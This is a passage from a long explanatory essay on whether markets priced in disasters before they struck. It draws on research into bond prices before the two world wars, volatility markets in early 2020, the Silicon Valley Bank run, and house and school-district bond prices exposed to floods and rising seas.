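With a 2% chance, the price is 1.2 lower beforehand and falls by 58.8 at the end. With a 50% chance, it is 30 lower beforehand and falls by another 30 at the end. A researcher who knows the total loss can therefore use the final fall to calculate the chance that buyers had in mind. Usually the total loss is uncertain too, because nobody knows on the first day how long a war or a pandemic will last.

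Little else changes in a week, so the cause of a sudden fall is usually clear. Over three years, interest rates, profits and taxes also change, so a gradual decline could have many causes. We can therefore learn a lot from dated prices about the last days before a shock, but much less about the years in which the danger grew.

### The summer of 1914

On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb shot the Austrian archduke Franz Ferdinand. Five weeks later most of Europe was at war. Niall Ferguson's *Earning from History* (2008) collects weekly figures for that summer from *The Economist*. The table shows government bond yields and the interest rate on first-class commercial bills, which were short-term loans to trading firms.

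| Date | Britain | France | Russia | Germany | Austria | Commercial bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | 3.33% | 3.59% | 4.13% | 3.90% | 4.71% | 2.4% |
| 10 July | 3.30% | 3.62% | 4.13% | 3.92% | 4.65% | 2.0% |
| 17 July | 3.29% | 3.62% | 4.13% | 3.92% | 4.94% | 2.1% |
| 24 July | 3.33% | 3.69% | 4.13% | 3.95% | 5.00% | 2.6% |
| 31 July | 3.55% | 3.64% | 4.24% | 4.11% | 5.13% | 5.0% |

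British government bonds had the same yield on 24 July, the day after Austria's ultimatum to Serbia, as two days before the assassination. A week later the yield had risen to 3.55%. These bonds never had to be repaid, so their price moved in inverse proportion to the yield and fell by about 6%. Only Austrian bonds moved noticeably earlier, in the week to 17 July. French yields also crept upwards, but they had started rising by 19 June, before the assassination.

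The daily record then stops. The Vienna exchange closed on 27 July, the other continental exchanges had closed by 30 July, and London and New York closed on 31 July. London didn't reopen until January. Brokers kept trading in the street, and the few prices *The Times* printed show British bonds down 9% and Austrian bonds down 23% by the end of the year. Closing the exchanges probably prevented a much bigger crash, so the recorded falls understate the shock.

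Ferguson's *Political risk and the international bond market* (2006) shows that political events moved London bond prices much less between 1881 and 1914 than between 1843 and 1880. Ferguson thinks the growing separation of national bond markets explains part of this change, but not why London was so slow to react in 1914, when war came to investors as "a bolt from the blue". An earlier version of the paper quotes a warning from the Warsaw financier Ivan Bloch, who estimated in 1899 that a great war would immediately cut the price of securities by 25% to 50%.

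### Were the flat prices right?

Historians describe a long series of crises that led to the war, which suggests that investors missed the warning signs. Ferguson concludes instead that war was not very likely in advance, because otherwise more people at the time would have seen it coming. This is a fair reply to historians, but it can't show whether prices were right, because it relies on the assumption that well-informed investors would have noticed a serious danger.

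Other evidence partly supports the reply. Crises over Morocco and the Balkans in the previous decade had ended without a general war, and investors who ignored them had been right. In a comment printed with Ferguson's paper, the economist Barry Eichengreen gives three possible reasons why markets stay calm in a dangerous world. The danger may be small, investors may underrate disasters that haven't happened for a long time, or other influences on prices may outweigh the effect of the danger. Eichengreen was writing about the years after 2001, but all three reasons could apply to 1914.

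Bloch's estimate can be used to test roughly how much the perceived risk of war could rise without visibly moving bond prices. Suppose investors expected a great war to cut the price of British bonds by a quarter. If they raised the chance of war from 2% to 10%, the price should have fallen by 2% and the yield should have risen from 3.33% to 3.40%. Nobody could have identified such a rise, because the yield had moved between 3.29% and 3.39% since early June for no obvious reason. If they had raised the chance to 30%, the yield would have reached about 3.58%. Given the figures for 24 July, it is therefore unlikely that London investors thought a ruinous war was probable, but we can't tell whether they put the chance at 2% or 10%.

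Bonds of countries closer to the danger may reveal more. In *Canary in a Coal Mine*, Hanedar, Göktan and İnce (2025) studied government bonds before 1914, using the Ottoman Empire as their main example. They used structural break tests, which look for dates when the behaviour of a price series changed lastingly. The tests determine the dates, so researchers can't choose them to fit a story, but researchers still decide which event each date belongs to. They suggest that uncertainty from regional conflicts in Africa and the Balkans led investors to begin anticipating major wars.

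Italy attacked Ottoman Libya in 1911, and the Balkan states attacked the empire the next year. The Economic History Society's *Ottoman stock returns during the Turco-Italian and Balkan Wars of 1910-1914* describes earlier work by Hanedar and others, which found that investors in two Ottoman bonds traded in Istanbul thought repayment less likely when these wars broke out. The empire was losing territory and tax revenue in both wars, so its bonds should have fallen even if nobody expected a larger war. Falling prices for the bonds of countries still at peace would be better evidence of foresight, but the great powers' bonds hardly moved. The Ottoman results show that bond buyers reacted to wars that had started, and are weaker evidence that anybody foresaw the next one.

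### The long wait for 1939

Investors behaved very differently before the Second World War. German bonds began to fall in London almost as soon as Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and French bonds began to fall in 1935. Polish bonds became more volatile from the spring of 1936, and Czech bonds from the spring of 1938. Shares in Vickers, Britain's biggest arms maker, rose fivefold between 1933 and 1936.

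Money also left London. The pound fell steadily against the dollar from February 1938 to March 1939, and the Bank of England was losing gold and dollars more than a year and a half before war broke out. After Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia under the Munich agreement in September 1938, prices recovered, but most only returned to the downward path they had been following before the previous week's panic.

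Ferguson suggests that investors had allowed for the war at least one year in advance, and perhaps three. He acknowledges that many factors affected the bond market, so the earlier moves may have other explanations. Many governments had defaulted or restricted payments abroad during the Depression, and Germany had stopped repaying the principal on much of its foreign debt in 1931, so its bonds were risky even without a war. The evidence from 1938 is stronger, because several kinds of asset moved in the directions that the First World War would have led investors to expect. For example, the shipping line Cunard did worst of the five large companies whose shares he tracked in London that year, and submarines had sunk many passenger ships in the earlier war.

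Opinion in the City of London was less pessimistic than prices implied. In January 1939 the governor of the Bank of England, Montagu Norman, still didn't believe that war was likely that year, and the *Financial Times* had supported the Munich agreement. But *The Economist* wrote in October 1938 that few people in the City could have failed to see a strong possibility of war, and contrasted this with the shock of 1914.

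Memory is the obvious explanation. Bankers in 1938 had lived through 1914, while those of 1914 had known only distant or short wars. Ferguson tentatively suggests that a world war stops influencing investors after about 25 years, but two wars are too few to test this.

Even investors who foresaw the war misjudged its effects. They had learned from 1914 to buy gold and American shares and to avoid British assets, but British shares then did better than either. From 1939 to 1948, British shares averaged 50% above their 1938 level after inflation and with dividends reinvested, compared with 25% for American shares. Prices can therefore move years before a catastrophe because investors correctly foresee the danger, even if those investors misjudge who will lose.

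### Four weeks in early 2020

Investors had much less time to anticipate Covid-19. The first confirmed American case became public on 21 January 2020, and on 12 February the news media reported 14,000 new cases in China's Hubei province. The S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, closed at a record high on 19 February.

Cheng (2020), in *Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied the next few weeks using the VIX, an index of how much American shares are likely to swing over the following 30 days. The index is calculated from the prices of options, which investors buy partly as insurance against a crash. On 19 February it was about 14, below its long-run average of about 20.

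Traders can also buy VIX futures, contracts that pay according to the level of the VIX on a set date. Because the VIX usually drifts back towards its average after a jump, a statistical model can forecast it reasonably well from its own past. Cheng re-estimated such a model every day, using only earlier data, and compared its forecasts with the futures price.

| Date | VIX | Forecast for 18 March | Futures price for 18 March |
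|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 33 | 30 | 26 |
| 12 March | 75 | 65 | 58 |

Futures should normally cost more than the forecast because, like fire insurance, they pay out when buyers most need the money. In early March they cost less than the forecast. The contract that cost 26 on 2 March eventually paid 70, but the forecast could have justified a price only 4 points higher. Most of the other 40 points came from later news, so calling the whole gain a missed opportunity relies on hindsight.

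Cheng also found the same pattern in autumn 2008. Over the whole history of VIX futures since 2004, gaps between price and forecast predicted later price changes about one for one. Buying futures when they were cheap and selling them when they were expensive would have earned 3.5% a month after trading costs and an adjustment for market risk. That estimate is imprecise (*t* = 2.3), and the early weeks of 2020 make the pattern considerably stronger. In the published version, Cheng and Pontiff report that futures prices stayed below the forecasts until mid-April 2020, and call this a puzzle for standard theories of asset prices.

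This is good evidence that traders reacted too slowly once the VIX had started to rise, but it doesn't show whether they should have been alarmed on 19 February. A forecast based on the VIX's own past can't account for a virus while the VIX is calm, so the claim that investors missed the danger in those first four weeks needs a separate estimate of how likely the outbreak was to spread.

### What investors said they believed

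Prices reflect both investors' beliefs about danger and the premium they demand for bearing it, but surveys can measure the beliefs directly. *Inside the Mind of a Stock Market Crash* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey of clients of the investment company Vanguard, conducted every two months since 2017. One round took place on 11 and 12 February 2020, a week before shares reached their record high. The researchers added a round on 11 and 12 March, after shares had fallen by about 20%, and the next regular round came in mid-April.

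In February the average investor expected shares to return about 6% over the next year, at the top of the range for the previous two years. That expectation fell to between 1% and 2% after the crash. Investors also raised their estimate of the chance of a fall of more than 30% within a year, from 4.5% to about 8%. The average forecast for the next ten years rose slightly, from 6.9% a year to 7.2%.

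The February answers contain no sign that these investors were worried about the virus, or that they saw a large danger and accepted it for a small reward. Prices were high because people were optimistic. But the crash doesn't prove that 4.5% was too low. Shares fell 34% by 23 March, yet a year after the survey they were well above where they had been on the day it was taken.

In the survey, investors who had been the most optimistic in February lowered their expectations the most and sold the most shares, while the most pessimistic left their holdings largely unchanged. This fits the idea that optimists keep prices up until news changes their minds. However, the respondents weren't typical of the whole market. Their median age was about 60, their median investment with Vanguard was $225,000, and most of the people invited didn't reply.

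Disaster-resilient shares had done well from 2014. Some investors may therefore have started to price in a pandemic years earlier, but the popularity of technology companies could also explain the shares' performance.

### A bank whose losses were public

Silicon Valley Bank lent to American start-ups and held their cash. Its deposits grew from $102 billion to $189 billion in 2021, and it put much of the money into safe long-term bonds. When the Federal Reserve raised interest rates in 2022, the bonds lost value.

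Accounting rules let a bank leave such losses out of its main figures if it plans to keep the bonds until they are repaid, but it must publish the bonds' market value. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had $91 billion of these bonds, with unrealised losses of more than $15 billion. American deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer, and it was also public that about 94% of the bank's deposits were uninsured.

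A small example shows why the two are worse together. Suppose a bank has 100 in bonds, 92 in deposits and 8 from shareholders, and higher interest rates have reduced the market value of the bonds to 91. If the depositors stay, the bonds eventually repay 100 and the shareholders keep their stake, though the bank earns little in the meantime. If depositors withdraw half their money, the bank must sell about half its bonds at a loss of 4.5, more than half of the shareholders' money. If they withdraw all of it, the bonds raise 91 and the bank owes 92. Uninsured depositors, unlike insured ones, therefore have a reason to leave before the others do.

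On the evening of 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise more than $2 billion from investors. Its shares lost more than 60% the next day, and customers tried to withdraw $42 billion, a quarter of all deposits. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March.

### Each weakness, but not the combination

In *Pricing Tail Risks*, Seay and Kimble (2025) compared the shares of 297 listed American banks with an index of regional banks to test whether investors in other banks had seen the danger. They left out the banks that failed, the banks that took over failed ones, and the eight American banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. They counted a bank's capital as thin if it would fall below 7% of risk-weighted assets after subtracting unrealised losses on bonds and loans.

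Between 3 and 8 March, banks with more uninsured deposits than average returned 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points less than other banks, depending on the study's controls. Banks with thin capital returned about 0.6 points less. A run would do the most damage at banks with both weaknesses, so their shares should have fallen by more than the sum of the two effects. Seay and Kimble found no such extra fall and concluded that investors had priced each weakness but not the combination.

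This result is weaker than it seems. The period before the failure covers only a few trading days, so a bank whose shares had already fallen in 2022 because of the danger would show little further change. With all the controls, the effects of the two separate weaknesses are significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard.

Having both weaknesses also had a modest extra effect after the run. Between 8 and 10 March, banks with both returned 1.2 points less than the separate effects would predict, again significant only at the 10% level. But the separate effects had become slightly positive, and the three estimates add up to about zero. The evidence is clearer for banks with little cash and few saleable bonds relative to the money that could leave quickly. They did worse by 1.2 points in those two days and by 4.7 points from then until the end of May, while the same shortage had made almost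 no difference beforehand.

In *Contagion Effects of the Silicon Valley Bank Run*, Choi, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yorulmazer (2024) studied the share prices of 224 banks. Banks whose shares had done worse than the S&P 500 between February 2022 and January 2023 also did worse in the weeks around Silicon Valley Bank's failure. For every 10 points a bank had lagged in the first period, it lagged by about 3 more in the second. Investors had therefore partly anticipated which banks were vulnerable.

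Choi and colleagues then examined which weaknesses accounted for this. Banks with many uninsured deposits or little cash had already done worse in 2022. Unrealised losses on bonds that banks planned to keep had no clear effect on returns that year but were among the strongest predictors afterwards. They mattered mainly for banks that also had many uninsured deposits, as the example above would suggest. Investors had not foreseen that banks with assets of $50 billion to $250 billion would suffer most at first.

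Both studies find that investors had noticed uninsured deposits, but neither finds that investors had accounted for uninsured deposits and bond losses together. The studies disagree about whether investors had noticed the losses on their own, perhaps because Seay and Kimble included loans as well as bonds and looked at a few days instead of a year.

Choi and colleagues defend the investors by arguing that the hidden losses would hurt shareholders only if depositors left, so shareholders had little reason to worry as long as depositors weren't worried. The argument resembles Dang, Gorton and Holmström's theory of debt that nobody needs to examine. It explains why investors ignored the losses, but it doesn't show that they were right to. Shareholders have to consider how likely depositors are to become worried, and the published figures made that question fairly obvious.

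### Were the bond losses the real danger?

Kelly and Rose (2025), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago paper *Rushing to Judgment and the Banking Crisis of 2023*, argue that most accounts concentrate on the wrong danger. Silvergate, which served cryptocurrency firms, was the first bank to close, announcing its closure within half an hour of Silicon Valley Bank's announcement. Signature, which also served cryptocurrency firms, failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. First Republic, whose customers included many people in the technology industry, failed on 1 May.

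These banks depended on two sectors that had shrunk in 2022, cryptocurrency and venture capital (investment in start-ups). Silvergate lost about half of its deposits in the last quarter of 2022. Silicon Valley Bank lost 12.5% of its deposits over the last three quarters of that year as its customers spent their cash. The banks' bond losses were less unusual. Signature's were only 27% of shareholders' equity, compared with about 65% for the industry.

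Share prices did much better by this measure of the danger. Kelly and Rose examined the 74 banks in two main indices from March 2022 to March 2023. The three largest falls were at Signature, Silicon Valley Bank and PacWest, which narrowly escaped failure two months later. First Republic had the fifth largest. Silvergate was too small for the indices, but its shares fell further than any of them.

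Shares in the exposed banks were thus cheaper than those of other banks well before the run, as the exposure test requires. But shares in a bank that serves a shrinking industry should fall even if there is no chance of a run, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the decline was due to the risk of a run. Kelly and Rose also started from the banks that got into trouble and asked what they had in common, which makes it easy to find a pattern. Seay and Kimble's broader sample partly supports their finding. Banks with ties to cryptocurrency or venture capital had lower returns in 2022 and again in the two days after 8 March, but after that liquidity and capital mattered more.

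| Study | Weaknesses that lowered share prices beforehand | What investors missed or learned late |
|---|---|---|
| Seay and Kimble | Uninsured deposits, thin capital | The two together, and a shortage of saleable assets |
| Choi and colleagues | Uninsured deposits, little cash | Unrealised bond losses, and the trouble at mid-sized banks |
| Kelly and Rose | Reliance on cryptocurrency and venture capital | Silvergate's closure, and how fast Silicon Valley Bank was losing deposits |

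### How early did prices move?

The lead time depends as much on which asset one looks at as on which shock.

| Shock | What moved | When | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain enters the war, 4 August 1914 | Austrian bonds | Week to 17 July | Under three weeks |
| | British bonds | Last week of July | A few days |
| Britain enters the war, 3 September 1939 | French bonds | From 1935 | Four years, with other possible causes |
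| | The pound | From February 1938 | A year and a half |
| Health officials declare a pandemic, 11 March 2020 | American shares | From 24 February | 16 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank fails, 10 March 2023 | Shares in banks that served cryptocurrency and technology firms | During the previous year | Up to a year |
| | Shares in other banks with few saleable assets | After 8 March | None |

The assets closest to the danger generally moved first. In 1914 they were Austrian bonds, and in 2023 they were shares in banks whose customers were running out of money. General indices moved late, so narrow, exposed assets are a better place to look for a warning than the whole market, but they are much harder to identify in advance.

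The 1939 war was the only one of the four shocks for which many different prices moved more than a year ahead, and the only one for which investors remembered a recent, similar disaster. In 2020 prices moved two weeks ahead, which is enough time for a fund manager to sell shares but not for a hospital to train nurses.

### Cases that all ended in disaster

These four episodes are famous because the disaster happened, and choosing cases that way makes investors look more surprised than they generally are. Take the bond that loses 60 in a war, and suppose there are 100 international crises, each with a 10% chance of leading to war. Buyers know the odds, so they take 6 off the price in each crisis. The price falls by another 54 in the ten crises that end in war and recovers by 6 in the other 90. Total gains and losses are both 540, so buyers were right on average. But a historian who studies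 only the ten wars will find that the price had fallen by only a tenth of the full loss before each war.

Studying only crises that ended in war can also make correct prices look slow to adjust. Suppose each crisis begins with a 10% chance of war, and war lowers the price by 60. A quarter of crises worsen, raising the chance of war to 40%, and the rest end peacefully. In every crisis that leads to war, the price is first 6 below its peacetime level, then 24, then 60. It falls with each piece of news, as though investors had underreacted, even though it was fair at every stage. The historian's sample leaves out the crises that ended peacefully, in which the price recovered.

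Cheng's test largely avoids this problem because it uses every month since 2004, including calm ones, but the evidence from the two world wars does not. Early price moves can also be false alarms. In the summer of 1950, investors bid up copper, tin and rubber after the Korean War broke out, but no world war followed. A fairer test would include that episode and the crises over Morocco and the Balkans.

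Kelly and Rose report that 722 American banks had unrealised bond losses of more than half their core capital in the third quarter of 2022. Four banks closed in the spring of 2023. Even if all four were among the 722, which is doubtful because Signature's losses were modest, that would be a failure rate of about one in 180. An investor who expected all 722 to fail would have been wrong about nearly every one.

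Shares in the banks that survived also did badly. By late May 2023 the average bank in Choi and colleagues' sample had lagged the S&P 500 by 30 percentage points since the start of February. But if shareholders had put the chance of such a panic at 5%, they should have marked bank shares down by only 1.5% beforehand, too little to detect in a year when interest rates were moving every bank's shares by far more.

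## House and bond prices in places exposed to floods, rising seas and earthquakes

Houses are easier to compare than banks, because two houses on the same street can be almost identical except that one stands a few feet lower. Houses also last for decades, and governments publish maps showing which ones are likely to flood, so buyers have the time and information to pay less for the riskier house long before a flood.

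### Comparing similar houses

To apply the exposure test to property, economists collect thousands of sale prices along with each house's size, age, location and exposure to the danger. They estimate how much size, age and location add to the price, and treat the remaining price gap between exposed and unexposed houses as the value buyers place on the risk.

The effect of flood risk on house prices is hard to measure mainly because people like living near water. Hino and Burke (2021), in *The effect of information about climate risk on property values*, list earlier American estimates that range from a 75.5% discount for homes in flood zones to a 61% premium. In their own comparison of 17.6 million sales, they found a 1.7% premium, even after allowing for many features of each house. Flood risk itself should not raise a home's price, so the comparison must have missed some of the attractions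 of living near water.

Hino and Burke compared prices of the same house before and after changes to the federal government's flood maps. The government's flood zones cover land with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and it redraws them at different times in different places. When a new map moves a house into the zone, the river view stays the same, but buyers learn something about the risk and many have to buy flood insurance. Using 5.65 million sales between 1997 and 2017, Hino and Burke found that being moved into the zone lowered a house's price by 2.1%, with a plausible range from a 4.2% fall to no fall.

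### What a flood risk should cost

To judge whether 2.1% is enough, we need to know what a fully informed buyer would take off. Suppose a house would be worth $300,000 if it could never flood. It has a 1% chance of flooding each year, and a flood would do $100,000 of damage, so the expected loss is $1,000 a year. If the risk lasts indefinitely, then

discount = expected yearly loss / interest rate

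At an interest rate of 5%, the discount is $20,000, or 6.7% of the price, because $20,000 in the bank would earn $1,000 a year, enough to cover the average loss for ever. If the expected loss grows each year, perhaps because the climate is changing, we divide the first year's expected loss by the interest rate minus the growth rate.

| Interest rate | Fair discount if the loss stays at $1,000 a year | Fair discount if the loss grows by 2% a year |
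|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| 5% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 7% | 4.8% | 6.7% |

The right discount therefore depends heavily on assumptions that nobody can check. A family with most of its wealth in one house might also want a larger discount as a risk premium, and a family that expects the government to pay for repairs would accept a smaller one.

Few buyers know the expected flood damage to a particular house, so Hino and Burke used the cost of fully insuring it instead. They estimated that an informed buyer would pay 4.7% less for the house because of flood risk at an interest rate of 7%, and 10.6% less at a rate of 3%. The actual discount was less than half of 4.7%.

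### How overvalued are homes in flood zones?

Hino and Burke applied this shortfall to 3.8 million single-family homes in mapped flood zones, which were worth about $993 billion. At an interest rate of 5%, the homes were overvalued by $43.8 billion, or about 4% of their price. The overvaluation drops to $26 billion at 7% and rises to $85 billion at 3%. These figures assume that the flood maps are right and that insurance costs will stay the same, so they leave out any future change in the climate.

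A later estimate reported by the magazine Financial Advisor is much higher, at $121 billion to $237 billion. The researchers compared prices with expected flood damage between 2020 and 2050, allowing for climate change, instead of with insurance costs. They also included homes outside the official zones, which account for more than two-thirds of the total, and assumed that buyers of those homes pay no less because of flood risk. Relaxing this assumption lowers the total by 2% to 22%, a smaller effect than that of the choice of interest rate.

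Expected disaster aid may explain part of the gap between house prices and what the full risk would justify. A family that expects aid to cover some of its losses can sensibly pay more for a house, and taxpayers bear the difference. Lenders similarly accept low yields on the bonds of banks they expect the government to rescue.

But there is good evidence that many buyers don't know the risk. Hino and Burke cite a survey of homeowners in Colorado flood zones, in which only 8% had learned of the risk before making an offer, and 69% said they would have changed their offer had they known the risk and the cost of insurance. In the states that require sellers to disclose the most about flooding, the discount for flood risk was 4.1%. Businesses, which often have more experience of buying property, paid 6.9% less, about the discount an informed buyer would want at an interest rate of 5%. Other buyers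 paid 1.8% less. The magazine's article also describes an experiment in which the property website Redfin showed flood scores to half of 17.5 million users. People who saw the scores were willing to give up other features for a home with a better score, and Democrats and Republicans responded similarly.

Hino and Burke also tested whether prices fell before new flood maps became official, since the maps take years to prepare and well-informed buyers could have started to pay less early. They found no fall in prices when they dated each map change two years early. They also found no discount on homes in the "500-year" zone, where the yearly chance of flooding is lower but still at least 0.2%. In the worked example, a 0.2% chance would justify a discount of 1.3%, and their estimate is precise enough to rule out a discount that large. Buyers evidently respond more to the official line on the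 map, and the insurance bill that comes with it, than to the underlying danger.

### Discounts that fade

If buyers learn about a danger mainly from experience, discounts on exposed homes should appear after a disaster and then shrink. Bin and Landry (*Changes in implicit flood risk premiums*, 2013) found this pattern in Pitt County, North Carolina. Before Hurricane Fran in 1996, homes in the flood zone sold for no less than similar homes outside it. After Fran they sold for 5.7% less, and after Hurricane Floyd three years later for 8.8% less. In a separate sample of more recent sales, the discount had essentially disappeared five or six years after Floyd.

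A flood can reasonably change people's estimate of the risk, but the change should not fade so quickly. In the earlier example of two analysts who put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2% and 4%, it took about 34 quiet years to cancel out the evidence from one catastrophe. In Pitt County, the discount faded in about a sixth of that time. Prices must therefore have been wrong at some point, whether before the storms, just after them, or once the discount had faded.

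House prices may fall after a storm simply because water damaged the houses. Gibson, Mullins and Hill (2019) partly ruled this out in New York City, where the government published new flood maps around the time of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Homes that Sandy hadn't flooded, but which the new maps placed in the flood zone, lost 18% of their value. The new maps reflected three decades of climate change, so the danger had been growing for years before prices reacted.

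House prices in some local markets continue to reflect flood risk. *Flood Hazards, Insurance Rates, and Amenities* (Bin, Kruse and Landry, 2008) found that the discount for flood risk in Carteret County, on the North Carolina coast, roughly equalled the value of future insurance premiums. Hino and Burke found discounts about four percentage points larger in counties where more than a tenth of homes are in a flood zone, presumably because people there hear about floods more often.

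Evidence from earthquakes is more mixed. Beron, Murdoch and colleagues (1997) compared house prices in the San Francisco Bay Area before and after the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. Buyers paid less to avoid earthquake damage afterwards, which suggests that they had previously overestimated the danger. In Japan, by contrast, Naoi, Seko and Sumita (2009) found that discounts in earthquake-prone areas grew after large earthquakes. Californians had heard for decades that a "Big One" was coming, so a damaging but survivable earthquake may have reassured them. If so, a disaster can raise or lower prices in risky areas, depending on how it compares with what people had feared.

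### Homes that the sea may reach

Floods happen often enough for buyers to learn from them. Rising seas will permanently cover some homes that have never flooded, mostly many decades from now, so a discount on those homes is better evidence of foresight than a discount for flood risk.

Bernstein, Gustafson and Lewis (2019), in *Disaster on the Horizon*, found that US homes exposed to sea level rise sell for about 7% less than similar unexposed homes. They counted a home as exposed if a six-foot rise would flood it at the highest tide. Their main test used more than 460,000 sales between 2007 and 2016, all within a quarter of a mile of the coast. They compared homes sold in the same month and ZIP code, with the same number of bedrooms, at nearly the same distance from the sea and within two metres of each other in elevation.

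The discount was largest for homes the sea would reach soonest, at 14.7% for those that a one-foot rise would flood and 4.4% for those that only a six-foot rise would reach. Bernstein and colleagues found no gap in rents, which suggests that the discount doesn't reflect current drawbacks such as damp or a worse view, since tenants should pay less for those too.

To see whether 4.4% is a sensible discount, suppose the sea will make a house worthless in *T* years:

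discount = 1 / (1 + interest rate)^*T*

Bernstein and colleagues used a low interest rate, about 2.5% judging by their figures, that other economists had estimated from the prices of very long leases. At that rate, the 4.4% discount implies that buyers expect a six-foot rise in about 122 years, and the 95% confidence intervals of these estimates include the official projections of the time. At a 5% rate, a total loss 122 years away would justify a discount of only 0.3%. The same 4.4% could reflect accurate foresight or an overreaction, depending on an interest rate that nobody observes directly.

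### Rising land and sinking land

Murfin and Spiegel reached the opposite conclusion from another comparison. The land itself is rising in parts of Alaska, where the glaciers that once weighed it down have melted, and sinking in parts of Texas, for example where people have pumped out groundwater. Low (2021), in *The Reason Rising Seas Aren't Causing Coastal Property Value Declines*, contrasts Juneau, where the land is rising faster than the sea, with Galveston, one of the fastest-sinking places in the country.

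If house prices reflect future sea level rise, elevation should be worth more where land is sinking, because the water will arrive sooner. The sea is rising by about an eighth of an inch a year, and at that pace it would take 480 years to reach a home five feet above high tide. It would take half as long if the land were sinking at the same speed, and it would never reach the home if the land were rising at that speed. (Scientists expect the sea to rise faster in future, which shortens these times.) Murfin and Spiegel (2020), in *Is the Risk of Sea Level Rise Capitalized in Residential Real Estate?*, found no sign that elevation is worth more where land is sinking. They describe their estimates as precise nulls, which means that the data rule out all but small effects.

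| | Bernstein and colleagues | Murfin and Spiegel |
|---|---|---|
| Homes compared | Near neighbours, one slightly lower than the other | Homes of similar elevation in regions where land moves differently |
| Sales | 2007 to 2016, within a quarter of a mile of the coast | Late 1960s to 2017, within 30 kilometres of the coast |
| Result | 7% discount | Little or no discount |
| What could mislead it | Unrecorded differences between lower and higher homes | Buyers who don't know that the land is moving |

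The comparison between regions is less likely to be distorted by other drawbacks of low-lying homes, such as damp cellars, but it assumes that buyers know about local land movement. Buyers who have read only about global sea levels might pay extra for elevation in both Juneau and Galveston, and the comparison would then show no effect. The comparison between neighbouring homes can detect this premium, but part of it might reflect those other drawbacks.

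The size of the discount also depends on when the homes were sold. Bernstein and colleagues found that the discount on second homes and rental properties grew from 8.7% to 14.8% after 2014, by which time scientists had raised their projections of sea level rise. Sales from the 1970s are unlikely to show this effect.

### Buyers who disagree about the climate

Baldauf, Garlappi and Yannelis (2020), in *Does Climate Change Affect Real Estate Prices?*, offer another explanation for the conflict. They matched sales of more than ten million homes with a county-level survey of belief in climate change. Where the share of believers was one standard deviation above the national average, homes projected to be underwater sold for about 7% less. Land is sinking fastest in places such as Texas and Louisiana, which have more sceptics, so a test that relies on sinking land mostly measures the prices that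 sceptics pay.

Exposed homes are cheaper in believers' neighbourhoods, and sceptics could close the gap by buying them. Baldauf and colleagues suggest that they don't because people prefer to live among others who think as they do, and won't move for a modest saving. Their result shows that at least one group is wrong, but not whether believers discount exposed homes too much or sceptics too little.

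Bernstein and colleagues found that local beliefs affect prices only when the buyers live in the house. These buyers paid 8.5% less for exposed homes in the counties most worried about climate change, but no less on average across the country. Buyers of second homes and rental properties paid about 10% less, whatever the local opinion. They tend to have higher incomes, and Bernstein and colleagues regard them as better informed. The difference between the two groups resembles the one between businesses and families in flood zones.

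### Fewer sales, then lower prices

In Florida, buyers seem to have lost interest in homes exposed to rising seas years before the relative prices of those homes fell. *Neglected No More* (Keys and Mulder, 2022) compares coastal communities with different exposure to rising seas. Between 2013 and 2016, sales in the most exposed communities fell by 20% relative to the less exposed ones, while prices in both groups rose together. Sellers kept asking for high prices, and unsold homes accumulated. Prices in the exposed communities had fallen by about 5% relative to the others only by 2019. Owners who refuse to sell for less than their neighbours got can delay a fall in prices for years, so the number of sales gave an earlier warning than the price.

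However, the magazine article on the Redfin experiment also cites a 2022 paper in which economists at the mortgage company Freddie Mac found no discount on exposed homes in Florida. On Long Island, *Sea Level Rise and Home Prices* tracked homes that sold more than once, which removes the effect of permanent differences between homes, such as a view. Between 2000 and 2017, exposed homes gained value 0.8 percentage points a year more slowly than others, which would add up to a gap of about 13% over the whole period.

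Recent work tends to find that homes exposed to rising seas sell at a discount. In *Sea Level Rise and Effects on House Prices*, Phan and Weitzel (2025) matched new high-resolution maps with American sales and found that homes sell for less when the sea is expected to reach them sooner or cover them more deeply. They count about 2.8 million single-family homes that would flood if the sea rose by up to ten feet, most of them only after the first five feet. They haven't yet published the size of the discount. *Global sea level rise affects house prices in coastal cities* (2026) reports an effect outside the United States as well.

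In a July 2026 review, *Managing Unpriced Climate Risks in US Housing Markets*, Gourevitch, French and colleagues conclude that American house prices don't fully reflect climate risks, and warn that prices could adjust suddenly if buyers' perceptions change. They favour a gradual correction through better information, fewer subsidies for building in dangerous places and more public spending on protection.

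### Lending to coastal school districts

School districts in the United States borrow by selling municipal bonds and usually repay them from local property taxes, so lenders to a coastal district should care whether its homes will still be there. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Gustafson and colleagues (2022), in *Sea Level Rise Exposure and Municipal Bond Yields*, compared the bonds of districts in the same county that differ in how many homes a six-foot rise in sea level would flood.

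Exposure made no significant difference to bond yields until 2013. By 2015, a district with about ten percentage points more of its homes exposed paid an extra 0.053 percentage points a year. That is only $5,300 a year on a $10 million loan, but it is 9% of the average credit spread. If lenders expected to lose 60% of the loan in a default and wanted no risk premium, the extra yield would compensate them for a rise of about 0.09 percentage points in the annual chance of default. This implies that they expected some damage but not a catastrophe.

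The extra yield was larger on bonds with more years to maturity, as we would expect if lenders were worried about the distant future. After accounting for storm surge risk, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues attribute most of the extra yield to rising seas.

Uncertainty seems to have mattered more than falling house prices. The extra yield followed the disagreement between scientific projections more closely than it followed the middle projection, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for local house prices. A wider range of outcomes hurts lenders because they don't share in the good ones. Suppose a district owes 80 and its future taxes are worth 100 on average. If the taxes turn out to be worth either 90 or 110, lenders always get their money back. If they turn out to be worth either 70 or 130, the average is the same, but lenders lose 10 half of the time.

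An earlier study by Painter found a much larger effect and dated it to 2007. When Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues repeated that analysis, the effect peaked in 2009 and then faded, so it may reflect which cities the recession hit hardest. The later date of 2013 fits the science better, since worst-case projections of sea-level rise increased sharply in the years before it. In 2007 the United Nations climate panel projected a rise of at most 0.59 metres by 2100, but by 2018 the highest projections had reached 2.5 metres.

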